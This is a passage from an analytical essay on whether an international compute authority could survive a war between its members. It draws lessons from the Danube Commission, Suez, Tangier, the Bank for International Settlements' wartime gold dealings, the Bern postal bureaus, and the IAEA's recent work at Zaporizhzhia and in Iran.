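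When Britain was at war, it applied the convention differently. In August 1914, German and Austrian merchant ships took refuge in the canal's ports, where the British could not lawfully capture them. That October the Egyptian authorities escorted many of them out to sea, and British warships captured them beyond the three-mile limit. British courts later held that the convention protected ships in transit but did not entitle them to shelter in the ports indefinitely. That was an arguable reading of the text, but the courts making it belonged to one side in the war.

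The Ottoman Empire had signed the convention and was still Egypt's nominal sovereign when it entered the war. It attacked the canal in February 1915, and British and French warships inside the canal helped drive its troops back. After the war, the Treaty of Versailles made Germany accept the transfer to Britain of the Sultan's powers under the convention. This made Britain legally responsible for protecting the canal, which it had closed to its enemies during the war.

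Much the same happened in the Second World War. British forces were in the Suez Canal zone under a 1936 treaty with Egypt, and enemy ships could not use the canal. From early 1941, German aircraft dropped mines into it, repeatedly halting traffic. The stoppages did not hurt German shipping, which was already shut out.

Brava would likewise have little reason to spare a compute pool that had shut it out but still served Arden.

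### Tangier, and the lighthouse again

Tangier faces Spain across the strait, close to the British base at Gibraltar. Britain, France and Spain each had reasons to keep the others from fortifying it, and in 1923 they agreed to make the city and its surroundings an international zone. Italy joined in 1928. Article 3 of the zone's statute gave Tangier "permanent neutrality" (FCDO, 1924). It banned hostile acts by, against or within the zone, and any installation there that could be useful in war. Foreign consuls on a Committee of Control supervised an assembly and a small police force.

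Spain sent troops into Tangier on 14 June 1940, the day German soldiers entered Paris. It was a party to the zone's statute and was not at war. It claimed to be safeguarding the zone's neutrality and promised that the occupation would be temporary. By the end of October it had brought in about 28 field guns and some larger artillery, which the Spanish commander called a purely defensive measure. A British minister told Parliament, according to Hansard, that on 3 November the commander closed the Committee of Control and the assembly and took charge as governor. Spain announced on 1 December that Tangier was now part of its zone of Morocco.

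The takeover never became serious enough for the other parties to fight over. France had collapsed. According to Sueiro Seoane's *La ciudad de los espías*, Britain accepted the occupation because it had more vital interests to protect, and followed a policy of appeasement and economic aid towards Spain. After Spain's first steps, the United States merely presumed that Spain would keep its assurances, and after the annexation it claimed only the trading rights that Britain negotiated, according to a critical American telegram of November 1944 published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian.

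The lighthouse at Cape Spartel, a few miles to the west, stayed under its own commission for another seven months. Spanish soldiers had already barred foreigners from some of the roads to it. In *The Chargé at Tangier (Childs) to the Secretary of State*, Childs (1941) reported that on 30 June he had handed the Spanish commander a memorandum on American treaty rights. Spain took over the lighthouse five days later. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that his government had protested, as had the commission's members collectively (Hansard, 1941). When an MP asked whether Germany had been behind the takeover, Eden would not answer for Spain.

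The United States also protested, which according to the telegram of 1944 was its only direct approach to Spain on Tangier. It had never joined the 1923 statute on the city, but it was a party to the narrower 1865 convention on the lighthouse, which gave it a legal right to object. A compute authority might also gain from having many small members with a formal interest in its sites, although in this case their objections didn't get the lighthouse back.

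The war clause of 1865 was meant for hostilities among the parties or between one of them and Morocco. But Spain was at peace with the other parties when it took the lighthouse, and its army already controlled the surrounding country. Spanish troops left in October 1945, after the Allied victory, and the zone and the lighthouse returned to international control.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table lists the episodes separately because the Danube Commission's situation changed completely between 1877 and 1916, and again between the first and second halves of the First World War.

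| Episode | Military value | Who needed it kept open | Who controlled the ground | Outside power able to protect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Spartel, 1914–18 | Low | Ships of all countries | Morocco, under French control | None | Commission kept working; keeper exiled |
| Danube, 1877–78 | High | Mainly neutral traders | Ottoman Empire, under Russian attack | Britain, with a warship present | Works survived; river blocked for months |
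| Danube, 1914 to August 1916 | Moderate | Romania and its customers | Neutral Romania | None outside the war | Delegates met; most works stopped |
| Danube, August 1916 to 1918 | High | Each side, for its own use | Changed hands | None outside the war | All three kinds of neutrality lost |
| Suez, both world wars | Very high | Britain and its allies | Britain | None outside the war | Closed to one side, attacked by the other |
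| Tangier, 1940–45 | High | No power enough to fight for it | Spain | None willing | International rule suspended |

Control of the ground seems to be the most important of these conditions. Romania's neutrality allowed enemies to keep sitting together on the Commission in 1914 and again in 1939, and its entry into the war in 1916 broke up the Commission within weeks. Britain and Spain could set aside a guarantee because their troops were already there or nearby. The exception is Sulina in 1877, where the Commission's works survived even though one belligerent held the town and its enemy attacked it.

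In 1877, unlike in the other cases, a great power outside the war had a strong interest in the works and a ship in the harbour. Great powers had signed all four treaties, but their signatures were of little use once the guarantors were fighting each other, as in 1914, or had more urgent worries, as Britain had in 1940. This suggests that a guarantee of a compute authority by the United States and China might restrain Arden and Brava. It would do nothing in a war between the United States and China, unless other states had enough at stake and enough strength to replace them as guarantors.

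Low military value helped protect the lighthouse for a long time, and in theory an installation should also be safer if both sides need it. The evidence for the second point is thin, because in none of the six episodes did both belligerents clearly depend on the same installation for their wartime supplies. International bodies that ran services such as post and banking are a better place to look for mutual need. The lighthouse also shows that an asset with little military value can be lost when the territory around it is occupied, since Spain presumably took Tangier for reasons unrelated to the lighthouse.

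Four chosen cases can suggest conditions but can't prove them. If each of the four conditions (low military value, need on both sides, neutral ground and an outside protector) is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations, and six episodes can cover at most six of them. The episodes also aren't independent, since five of the six come from the same two world wars, and the Spanish army that occupied Tangier also took the lighthouse. The war of 1877 lasted less than a year, so the works at Sulina might have fared worse in a longer one. Arrangements that worked without incident are also less likely to have left protests and telegrams for historians to find.

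The Russian dam on the Danube blocked everyone, including British and Austrian merchants, so their governments had their own reason to object. By contrast, an allocating body could close Brava's account in seconds without cutting off any other member. Some members might get more computing time as a result, so Brava could expect less help from third states than the Danube Commission got in 1877.

In other respects computing power is easier to replace. Brava could rent chips in a third country if somebody was willing to supply them, whereas a grain ship at Galați, an inland port on the Danube, could reach the sea only by river. Reopening a closed account is also quicker than clearing a blocked channel. But an army can carry chips away, which it couldn't do with a pier or a canal.

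Chips also go out of date faster than harbours and piers. Tangier returned to international rule after five years with its harbour and streets still useful, and Hartley's stone piers at Sulina still stand. Chips that an occupier gave back after five years would probably be too old for frontier training, even if they all still worked.

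## Neutral banking, post and telegraphs in two world wars

An allocating body would look after something both sides in a war badly wanted. The closest precedent is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which kept gold for central banks on both sides of the Second World War. Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan agreed with Switzerland to create it in 1930, mainly to handle Germany's reparations from the First World War. Germany soon stopped paying, and the BIS became a bank for central banks, whose governors met in Basel every month.

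The BIS had no vault. It held gold in numbered accounts at central banks such as the Bank of England. To transfer gold in London from one customer to another, the BIS instructed the Bank of England to change the account entries, and the bars could stay where they were. An allocating body that rented space in its members' data centres would work in much the same way, with its ledger in one country and its machines in others.

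### Immunity in peace and war

The BIS's charter, reproduced in its *Basic Texts* (2019), made the bank and all funds entrusted to it immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation and limits on moving gold. Switzerland promised not to change the charter without the other governments' consent. In a separate agreement, Germany and its creditors promised similar protection in their own territory.

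By 1936 the governments thought these texts expressed their intention "imperfectly". A protocol signed in Brussels made clear that the immunity also covered property that any other institution held for the BIS, such as gold in London. Its preamble names sixteen governments, but not Germany's.

The texts expressly mention war, bind the host state and cover assets held in other people's buildings, so it would be hard to draft a stronger guarantee for a compute authority. Their first serious test came six months before the war.

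### The Czechoslovak gold

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Friedrich Müller, a special commissioner from Germany's central bank, the Reichsbank, came with them. He made the directors of the Czechoslovak National Bank sign transfer letters at gunpoint, according to an article on pecina.cz. The BIS accepts that they signed under duress, but says this emerged only later.

CIBUK, a British campaign site that is very critical of the BIS, describes two orders. One was for the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold from its Czechoslovak account at the Bank of England to its Reichsbank account there. The other was for the Bank of England to move almost 27 tonnes, which the Czechoslovaks held in London in their own name, into a BIS account. The second transfer failed because Britain had blocked Czechoslovak assets.

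The first took only a few days. Michálek (2017), in *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, dates the Prague letter to 18 March. The instruction reached London on 21 March, according to the Bank of England's internal history of the war. The Bank's staff were fairly sure the gold was Czechoslovak and believed, less certainly, that the receiving account was German. They moved nearly all of the gold, about £5.6 million worth, the same day. By the end of the month the Reichsbank had sent about £4 million of it to the Belgian and Dutch central banks and sold the rest in London.

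The governor of the Bank of France wanted to protest. He telephoned Montagu Norman, the governor of the Bank of England, and proposed that they ask the BIS's president not to transfer any Czechoslovak assets until the board next met. Norman refused because he thought it would be wrong, and dangerous for the BIS's future, to put political pressure on its president.

British politicians learned of the transfer in May. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, called the story a mare's nest. On 26 May the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir John Simon, asked Norman whether the Bank of England still held the gold. It had been gone for two months, but Norman avoided the question, replying that the bank couldn't tell whether gold in BIS accounts belonged to the BIS or to its customers. Simon told the House of Commons on 5 June that the agreements of 1930 and 1936 prevented the government from stopping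 such transfers.

The BIS impartially carried out central banks' orders without asking about politics. In March 1939, this practice gave a quarter of Czechoslovakia's gold reserves to Germany, which had just invaded it. The BIS's immunity made things worse, because Britain could freeze gold that Czechoslovakia held in its own name but, on the British government's reading of the treaties, not gold it had entrusted to the BIS.

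In the Commons debate recorded in Hansard (1939), the backbench MP Gurney Braithwaite gave the standard defence, that a banker must hand over a depositor's money on request even if he knows it will serve an immoral purpose. Robert Boothby thought the government was on sound legal ground, but complained that the bank's main function now seemed to be moving money from democracies to totalitarian states. Braithwaite's argument works only if the request really comes from the depositor, and he conceded that people also hand over money under duress in a bank robbery.

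Czechoslovakia had 96.6 tonnes of gold before the war and lost almost 45.5, according to CNB, the Czech central bank. Some of it came back, but the largest part arrived only in 1982. Michálek attributes the delay to American pressure.

A compute authority would face the same problem if Arden occupied Brava's capital and Brava's science ministry then asked the authority to transfer the country's 200,000 chips to Arden. The treaty could freeze all transfers between two members whenever one had troops on the other's territory. The director would only have to establish whether the troops were there, which is usually public knowledge. This rule would have stopped the 1939 transfer, but it would also delay some honest requests. A puppet government could also get around it by sending the chips to a third country first, so the freeze would have to cover transfers to any other member.

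### What Britain did when the war began

In June 1939 the British government said that it could not interfere with BIS instructions, even in a case that helped Germany. In September, once Britain was at war, it decided that the Bank of England must consult the Treasury before obeying any BIS order and must refuse orders likely to benefit the enemy. Norman objected that this contradicted everything the government had said in public about the immunities and would help enemy propaganda. The government went ahead, but promised to authorise orders once satisfied they were for neutral owners.

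The immunity therefore worked in peacetime, when Britain had little to gain by breaking it, but gave way within days in a war, even though it was written to apply "in time of war". In terms of the earlier inequality, the gain from breaking the guarantee had risen sharply, and Britain had little to fear from third states because it promised to protect neutral owners. Governments hosting a compute pool would probably do the same and check every job on their territory for benefit to the enemy, regardless of the treaty.

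The control had gaps. On 14 October 1939 the BIS moved a small German gold account, which had held about 60 kg when the war began, from London to Bern. The Bank of England would not have known who owned it, according to the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997). Confidential accounts protect customers from pressure by the host state, but they leave the host state unable to tell enemy property from neutral property and give it a reason to distrust every such account.

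### The bank's own rules

On 18 December 1939 the BIS sent its members a code of conduct, which BIS's *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997) quotes. It contains three promises:

- The BIS would not carry out operations for a belligerent's central bank in an enemy country's market or currency.
- It would not use its assets in one belligerent country to pay an enemy of that country, and would not hold gold there in its own name for such an enemy.
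- It would ask its correspondents for statements to make sure that no transaction broke these rules indirectly.

The board stopped meeting, but directors from countries at war with one another kept their seats and settled necessary business by letter. The president, Thomas McKittrick, was American, and his position became awkward when the United States entered the war. In early 1942 the Reichsbank was willing to keep him, but Nazi party leaders were not. That December a new Swiss chairman, acceptable to the British directors, nominated him again.

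Both sides had a reason to compromise. The British directors wanted the BIS to survive because they expected to need it after the war, while the Reichsbank and the Bank of Italy valued it as a place where enemies could talk once the fighting ended. Neither side needed much from the bank during the war, and both could preserve its postwar value by doing almost nothing. The BIS discouraged new business, and its currency trading fell from 348 million Swiss gold francs in the financial year 1939–40 to 4 million in 1943–44.

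### Gold from the Reichsbank

During the war the BIS received 13.5 tonnes of new gold from the Reichsbank, including 7.8 tonnes as interest on its investments in Germany. The BIS had made these investments under the reparations plan, and by September 1939 they made up 58% of its assets (294 million of 509 million Swiss gold francs). The Reichsbank paid interest on them until the last weeks of the war, and from January 1943 it paid entirely in gold. Andrew Crockett, who headed the BIS in 1997, found it strange that Germany kept servicing these debts while it was at war, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Mystery of Nazi Gold Lingers*.

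Some of the gold was stolen. Allied investigators used captured German records to trace 3.7 tonnes to the central banks of the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy. The Prussian Mint had melted down much of it and stamped the new bars with prewar dates. The BIS opened its books to the investigators and returned 3.74 tonnes in 1948, and the Allies dropped all further claims against the bank over looted gold.

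The 1939 code covered whom a transaction was for and which country it took place in. It did not require anyone to ask where the gold came from, so stolen bars could arrive in Bern without breaking it. The false dates are a fair excuse for part of the war, but a less convincing one after 22 February 1944, when the Allies issued a declaration on looted gold. The BIS's list of deposits shows another 2.6 tonnes arriving in Bern after that date, and in April 1945 the Reichsbank set aside another 1.5 tonnes for the BIS at Konstanz, on the German side of the border.

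Some of this business didn't help Germany. Its interest payments used gold that it could have spent on the war, and the BIS also kept paying dividends to British shareholders. Other services clearly helped the Reichsbank. Between June 1940 and March 1941 it paid the Yugoslav railways 4.7 tonnes of gold through the BIS, making the last payment less than three weeks before Germany invaded Yugoslavia. The BIS also sold the Reichsbank 5.5 tonnes of gold between October 1939 and January 1941, more than nine times what it sold the Bank of England in the whole war. The same code applied to both, but Britain had decided to deal with the BIS as little as possible. An open pool of computing time could become one-sided in the same way if one belligerent stopped using it out of suspicion and the other didn't.

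The code had no rule on who could act for an occupied member, and the BIS treated similar cases differently. It blocked the dividends it owed to the central banks of Norway, Greece, Yugoslavia and the three Baltic states. But it paid those of the Netherlands and of Bohemia-Moravia, the occupied Czech lands, through the Reichsbank, which deducted the same amount from the interest it owed the BIS.

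### The vote to close the bank

In July 1944 the Allied monetary conference at Bretton Woods recommended liquidating the BIS "at the earliest possible moment". According to the bank's own history, delegates saw no use for it once the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund existed. Hostility to the bank was another reason. Harry White, the US Treasury official behind one of the new institutions, called the BIS German-controlled and complained that its American president was doing business with Germans while American soldiers were fighting them.

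British officials disagreed. In October 1942 the Chancellor declared his "complete confidence" in McKittrick, and in June 1944 a Treasury letter mocked the idea that Britain had to leave the BIS at once to avoid being outwitted later by a defeated Germany. The Bank of England's directors believed that the BIS had been strictly impartial. Their view was defensible given the code's wording, but they had helped to run the institution they were judging.

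European central bankers lobbied to keep the BIS, and by early 1948 governments had dropped the plan to close it. It had already taken on new work in November 1947, when five European countries made it the agent for settling payments among them. In 1950 eighteen countries did the same through the European Payments Union. The BIS survived because it was useful to governments rebuilding trade, even though many people thought its wartime record was bad. A compute authority could not count on surviving for the same reason, because another pool of chips might replace it more easily than the central bankers could have replaced a trusted agent with experienced staff.

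### The post and telegraph bureaus in Bern

The BIS also settled debts between post offices by moving gold between central banks' accounts. The Universal Postal Union, whose members exchange mail on common terms, had asked it to do this in 1938. During the war the Reichsbank paid out 1.4 tonnes of gold this way, over 70% of it to Hungary. Its last payment to Belgium was on 7 May 1940, three days before the German invasion. The BIS's list shows no postal payment between Germany and a country it was then at war with, so the system kept working only between allies and neutrals.

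The postal union's bureau in Bern stayed open in both world wars, as did the telegraph union's, which had been there since 1869. Their clerks circulated notices about rates, routes and suspended services, published journals, and gave members the information they needed to run their own networks, but the bureaus did not carry messages themselves. The wars delayed postal congresses. One due in Madrid in 1914 opened in 1920, and after a congress in Buenos Aires in the spring of 1939, the next was not held until 1947.

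Ordinary mail between enemy countries stopped. Families divided by the Second World War relied on Red Cross forms with room for 25 words, or on letters forwarded through a neutral country. Prisoners' mail was the main exception. Each side held some of the other's soldiers and wanted news of its own, and the Swiss post office passed on huge quantities of letters and parcels. Mutual need is clearer here than in the neutral places described in the previous section. The service survived because either government could have retaliated at once by withholding the other side's letters.

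Telegraph lines had less protection. In August 1914 a British ship cut Germany's Atlantic cables within hours of the declaration of war. The telegraph convention of 1875 let any government suspend traffic as long as it told the others immediately. A suspension therefore did not break the treaty, and the bureau could circulate the notice and keep working.

Swiss administration also helped the postal and telegraph bureaus stay open. The Swiss government appointed the staff and supervised their work. It advanced the money for the bureaus' expenses and recovered it from members later, so a belligerent that paid late could not close them. The offices were small, and their lists of postal rates were of little use to an army. Switzerland was neutral and unoccupied in both wars. If Germany had invaded in 1940, good administration would hardly have saved the bureaus.

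War can make even harmless records unreliable. Between the wars, the telegraph union's bureau also kept an international list of radio frequencies, based on what governments reported. Governments at war had little reason to report the frequencies their armies were using, and in 1947 the members decided to draw up a new list. A compute authority's chip register could likewise become outdated during a war, even if its staff kept working.

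### The International Labour Organization moves to Montreal

In the summer of 1940, German and Italian forces and Vichy France surrounded Switzerland. The International Labour Organization (ILO), which drafts international standards on working conditions, feared that its Geneva headquarters would be cut off or occupied. Its American director, John Winant, first asked the United States to host it. The United States declined, but Canada agreed, and about forty officials moved to McGill University in Montreal that August, leaving a small staff in Geneva.

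The ILO kept working by moving from neutral Switzerland to Canada, which had been at war with Germany for almost a year. The move did less harm than it might have, because Germany and Italy had already left the organisation and Japan was leaving. The ILO held a conference in New York in 1941 and another in Philadelphia in 1944, where members adopted a declaration of its aims that is still part of its constitution. By then it was planning the peace with the Allies and was clearly not neutral.

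The BIS also left its headquarters in 1940, but it moved only to Château d'Oex, a village farther inside Switzerland, and returned to Basel in October. Staying in Switzerland preserved its relations with both sides at some risk to the staff, while the ILO chose safety and lost contact with much of occupied Europe.

A monitoring body could relocate as the ILO did, since its staff could travel by ship and most of its files would now fit on a few disks. But its inspectors would need access to both belligerents, and Brava would be unlikely to admit them if their headquarters had just moved to an ally of Arden. An allocating body could also move its managers, but not a hundred thousand chips and the 70 megawatts of power they need.

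### Records, messages and assets

A bureau that keeps records can often put off a dispute. If two governments both claim to speak for an occupied country, a clerk in Bern can print both notices, or neither, and leave the question to the peace conference. This works as long as the records don't help anyone fight, and the Bern bureaus were protected mainly because theirs didn't. A monitoring body would have a similarly small staff, but its list of Brava's data centres would be far more useful to Arden's air force than a list of Brava's postal rates.

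Carrying messages requires cooperation at both ends, so either belligerent can stop the service without interfering with the neutral office in the middle. Remote monitoring of chips would be just as fragile. Prisoners' mail suggests that a channel lasts longer when each side regularly receives something it wants through it. Two belligerents might each want to know that the other was not secretly training a far more powerful model, but a single meter reading is easier to doubt than a letter in handwriting that the prisoner's family recognizes.

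A body that holds assets has to decide on the day an order arrives. Obeying the letter from Prague would have helped somebody, and so would refusing it, and the BIS's president could not have avoided that by following the rules more carefully. He could only have chosen a different rule, and freezing the account was probably the best one available, because gold keeps its value and the BIS could have handed the same bars to a free Czechoslovakia in 1945. The Allies could also compensate robbed countries with any gold they found, in proportion to their losses, and the gold that reached Prague in 1982 was as good as it had been in 1939. Computing time held in escrow can't be kept and returned like gold, and a debt in computing operations would be almost worthless after a wait that long.

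## Technical bodies in the wars since 2022

The IAEA, the usual model for a monitoring body, has had to work during two wars between its members since 2022. It has kept experts at a nuclear plant on the front line in Ukraine for more than four years, but in Iran it can now monitor almost none of what it has to verify.

### The team at Zaporizhzhia

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest, in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, and its Ukrainian staff kept running it under occupation. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, led a mission there that September. Two experts stayed, and the agency has kept a small team at the plant ever since. By early 2026 the IAEA had people at all the Ukrainian nuclear plants affected by the war, so it was working on both sides of the front.

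The IAEA experts stay for some weeks until a new team relieves them. For the first two and a half years, they travelled through Ukrainian-held territory and crossed the front line, which required both armies to agree. Fighting delayed a changeover for weeks in early 2023. In December 2024, a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a changeover but injured no one. After another planned crossing did not go ahead in February 2025, the agency brought its next team in through Russian-held territory. Ukraine accused Russia of blocking the old route to force the change.

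That dispute was about sovereignty as well as safety. An inspector who reaches an occupied data centre in Brava through Arden may appear to accept Arden's control of it. A compute treaty could state that an inspector's route has no bearing on who owns the territory, though Brava might still reject reports from a team that arrived that way.

Once inside, the experts can see only what the Russian management allows. For long periods it kept them out of parts of the turbine halls and limited their conversations with staff. In July 2023 Ukraine alleged that Russian forces had put objects resembling explosives on the roofs of two reactor buildings. The experts got onto those roofs about a month later and found none, but their inspection could not show whether any had been there in July.

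Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first proposed a protection zone around the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, but Russia and Ukraine never agreed on one. In May 2023 he presented five principles to the UN Security Council, including that there should be no attacks from or against the plant. The principles did not end the danger. *Agenda item 6* (Fox, 2025), Australia's statement to the IAEA board, described some of the agency's seven conditions for nuclear safety in wartime as fully or partially compromised.

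The agency has had more success arranging repairs. The plant generates no power but needs electricity to cool its fuel (Reuters, *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link*, 2026). In November 2026 it lost its outside supply for the 28th time in the war (World Nuclear News, *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs*, 2026). When that happens, the agency asks both armies to hold their fire in a small area while crews clear mines and mend the line. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that during the eighth such ceasefire, which began on 15 October 2026, an IAEA team watched the crew work about two kilometres from the plant, with drones and gunfire nearby.

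The ninth ceasefire came into force on 5 December, ten days after the power failed. For those ten days the plant ran on diesel generators. The agency is also negotiating over fuel for the generators, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*. Its experts would escort the convoys, oversee the unloading and periodically check how the plant used the diesel.

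The agency often declines to say who carried out an attack. Drones killed workers at the plant on 30 October and 9 November 2026, and The Kyiv Independent notes that the agency did not say which side had sent them. This spares the attacker blame, but it probably helps to keep both governments talking to Grossi. In September he told the agency's board that both had engaged constructively over the seventh ceasefire, according to World Nuclear News' *Local ceasefire in place for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). The board, which consists of governments, has however passed resolutions calling on Russia to leave the plant.

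Both sides want the repairs because a release of radiation could harm either of them, and because each expects to own the plant after the war. These reasons make the service term in the earlier inequality large for both sides. A compute pool would lack this protection, because a data centre that loses power stops running without releasing anything dangerous.

### What inspectors could see in Iran

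Iran had already restricted inspections before the first strikes. In February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol that gave inspectors wider access, and they could no longer visit the workshops that made its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They still visited its declared nuclear facilities. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day.

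Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the International Atomic Energy Agency stopped its inspections there. The United States attacked three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

IAEA inspectors returned to Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station, in late August 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, over the next six months they visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the bombing had spared at least once, but none of the facilities that had been attacked. The thirteenth was a power station in the early stages of construction, with no nuclear material in it.

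The next day the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped for a second time. Over the following weeks the agency used commercial satellite images to identify damage to entrance buildings at the Natanz enrichment plant, to a heavy water plant and to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 1–3 June, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). In mid-September Grossi wrote that this was the agency's only field verification in Iran in more than six months.

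The latest report, of 13 November, lists further visits to Bushehr in September and October. According to a Persian version published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, inspectors counted the nuclear material there and prepared to check spent fuel before its move to dry storage in 2027. Iran refused every other visit the agency proposed. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

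The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the bombing began. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that, by the agency's yardstick, this would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth of such material within a month, but by November 2026 it had not checked the stock for 17 months. Satellite images showed vehicles at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where some of the uranium had been stored, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency could not tell what was happening at these sites.

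A gap of that length would be worse for compute. Inspectors who return to Iran can weigh the uranium they find and work out how much is missing. A finished training run leaves the chips looking just as they did before, and the resulting model can be on a disk in another country. At the rate used in the earlier examples, 100,000 chips left alone for those 17 months (518 days) could perform:

$$3.5 \times 10^{24} \times 518 \approx 1.8 \times 10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

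That is about 1,800 times the limit in MIRI's draft.

### Iran's case against the agency

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in the summer of 2025, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On the first day of bombing, Grossi had told the agency's board that nobody should attack a nuclear facility under any circumstances, and had recalled earlier resolutions that treat an attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of the UN Charter. The agency's summary of his statement contains no condemnation of Israel by name. Russia and Ukraine had both tolerated a similar reluctance to name an attacker at Zaporizhzhia, but Iran had less to gain from the agency's presence and took the omission as evidence of bias.

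Grossi nevertheless reached an agreement with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo on 9 September 2025. It set out procedures for inspecting all the declared sites, including the bombed ones, while allowing for Iran's security concerns. On 20 November the governments on the board, over which Grossi had no control, voted to demand a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day. Some visits to undamaged sites continued until the next war, but Grossi no longer had an agreement on inspecting the bombed ones.

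The board went further on 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution, and one of them was at war with Iran. The four sponsors praised the agency's "professional, independent, and impartial work" (Farrey, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). Iran's ambassador called the agency's reporting politically influenced and said that the resolution rewarded aggression (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

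The American and Israeli attacks, which Iran's spokesman blamed for its supposed breaches, can't explain all of them. The board's finding of 12 June 2025, a day before the bombing, concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had investigated for years. The attacks plainly matter to the newer dispute over access to the bombed plants. The board referred both disputes to the Security Council together, which made it harder to separate Iran's own conduct from the effects of the attacks.

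Najafi also defended Iran on legal grounds, saying that it had not suspended its obligations but that the attacks had made them impossible to perform, and that the agency had stopped inspecting first. He relied on the general law of treaties, which allows a state to suspend an obligation when it becomes impossible to perform or circumstances change fundamentally. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend the inspection agreement under any circumstances. In November, the four Western governments added that Grossi saw no technical reason why inspectors couldn't visit the bombed sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

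Iran's defence that inspections are too dangerous is most plausible for wrecked halls and blocked tunnels, while the country still expects air strikes. It is weaker for the research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, which inspectors visited in autumn 2025 but which Iran kept closed to them in the summer of 2026. Bushehr reopened to inspectors despite reported attacks on its site. Russia supplies Bushehr's fuel, and Iran may not want to risk that supply. If so, the value of a service again mattered more than the physical danger.

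Iran also fears how inspectors' findings might be used. In November it told member states that the United States, as a board member, would inevitably learn them, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use them for further attacks. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran also pointed to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The large enrichment plants were public knowledge long before the war, so inspectors' reports would have helped little in identifying them as targets. Much of the new Isfahan plant's value to Iran, however, may depend on its location staying secret.

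In the earlier example, Brava might stop inspections on the same grounds. Its fear would be better founded under MIRI's draft, because the inspectorate would pass everything to the United States and China. During a war, a compute authority could restrict the location and contents of each site to its own staff and give its board only the staff's conclusions. The board would then have to trust staff whose evidence it couldn't see, and the governments that sponsored the Iran resolutions might well refuse to do that.

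Iran has said it would accept inspections again as part of a wider settlement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June that provided for diluting the enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, but Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. In its November report, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The agency also repeated that it could not confirm that no declared material had been diverted. That finding alone would disqualify a country from the IAEA's fuel bank, whether or not it had diverted anything.

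### Joint projects after the invasion of Ukraine

Allocating bodies are more like the large scientific projects that Russia shared with Western countries in 2022. CERN ended most of its cooperation with Russia. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, kept Russia as a member. The International Space Station continued to fly with both Russians and Americans on board.

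Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, but hundreds of its scientists worked on the experiments there. CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022. It then gave notice that it would not renew the five-year cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. Scientists employed by Russian institutes had to leave the experiments or find an employer elsewhere. The council nevertheless kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, an international body whose main contributor is Russia.

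ITER's seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They contribute mostly by making parts of the reactor. Russia was responsible for about 9% of the construction, including a ring-shaped magnet nine metres across. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, during the war in Ukraine, and reached the site in February 2023.

Russian engines help keep the International Space Station in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of its power. In July 2022 the two space agencies agreed to carry each other's crew, so that the station would have at least one American and one Russian aboard even if one country's spacecraft couldn't fly. The same month, Russian cosmonauts posed on the station with the flags of the two Russian-backed "republics" in eastern Ukraine. NASA rebuked Russia for using the station to support the war,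 but the two agencies kept running the station together. In 2023 Russia agreed to stay in the partnership until at least 2028.

A fourth project was the ExoMars rover. The European Space Agency (ESA) planned to launch it on a Russian rocket in September 2022 and land it on Mars with a Russian-built platform. ESA suspended the mission in March 2022 and ended its cooperation with Russia on the mission that July.

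| Project | What it needed from Russia | How cooperation could end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Equipment and researchers, mostly replaceable | The council could let the agreement expire | Mostly ended in 2024 |
| ITER | Large parts already in production | No procedure for expulsion; a member that leaves still owes its share of construction | Russia stayed |
| Space station | Engines and spacecraft in constant use | No procedure for expulsion; a partner can leave with a year's notice | Russia stayed |
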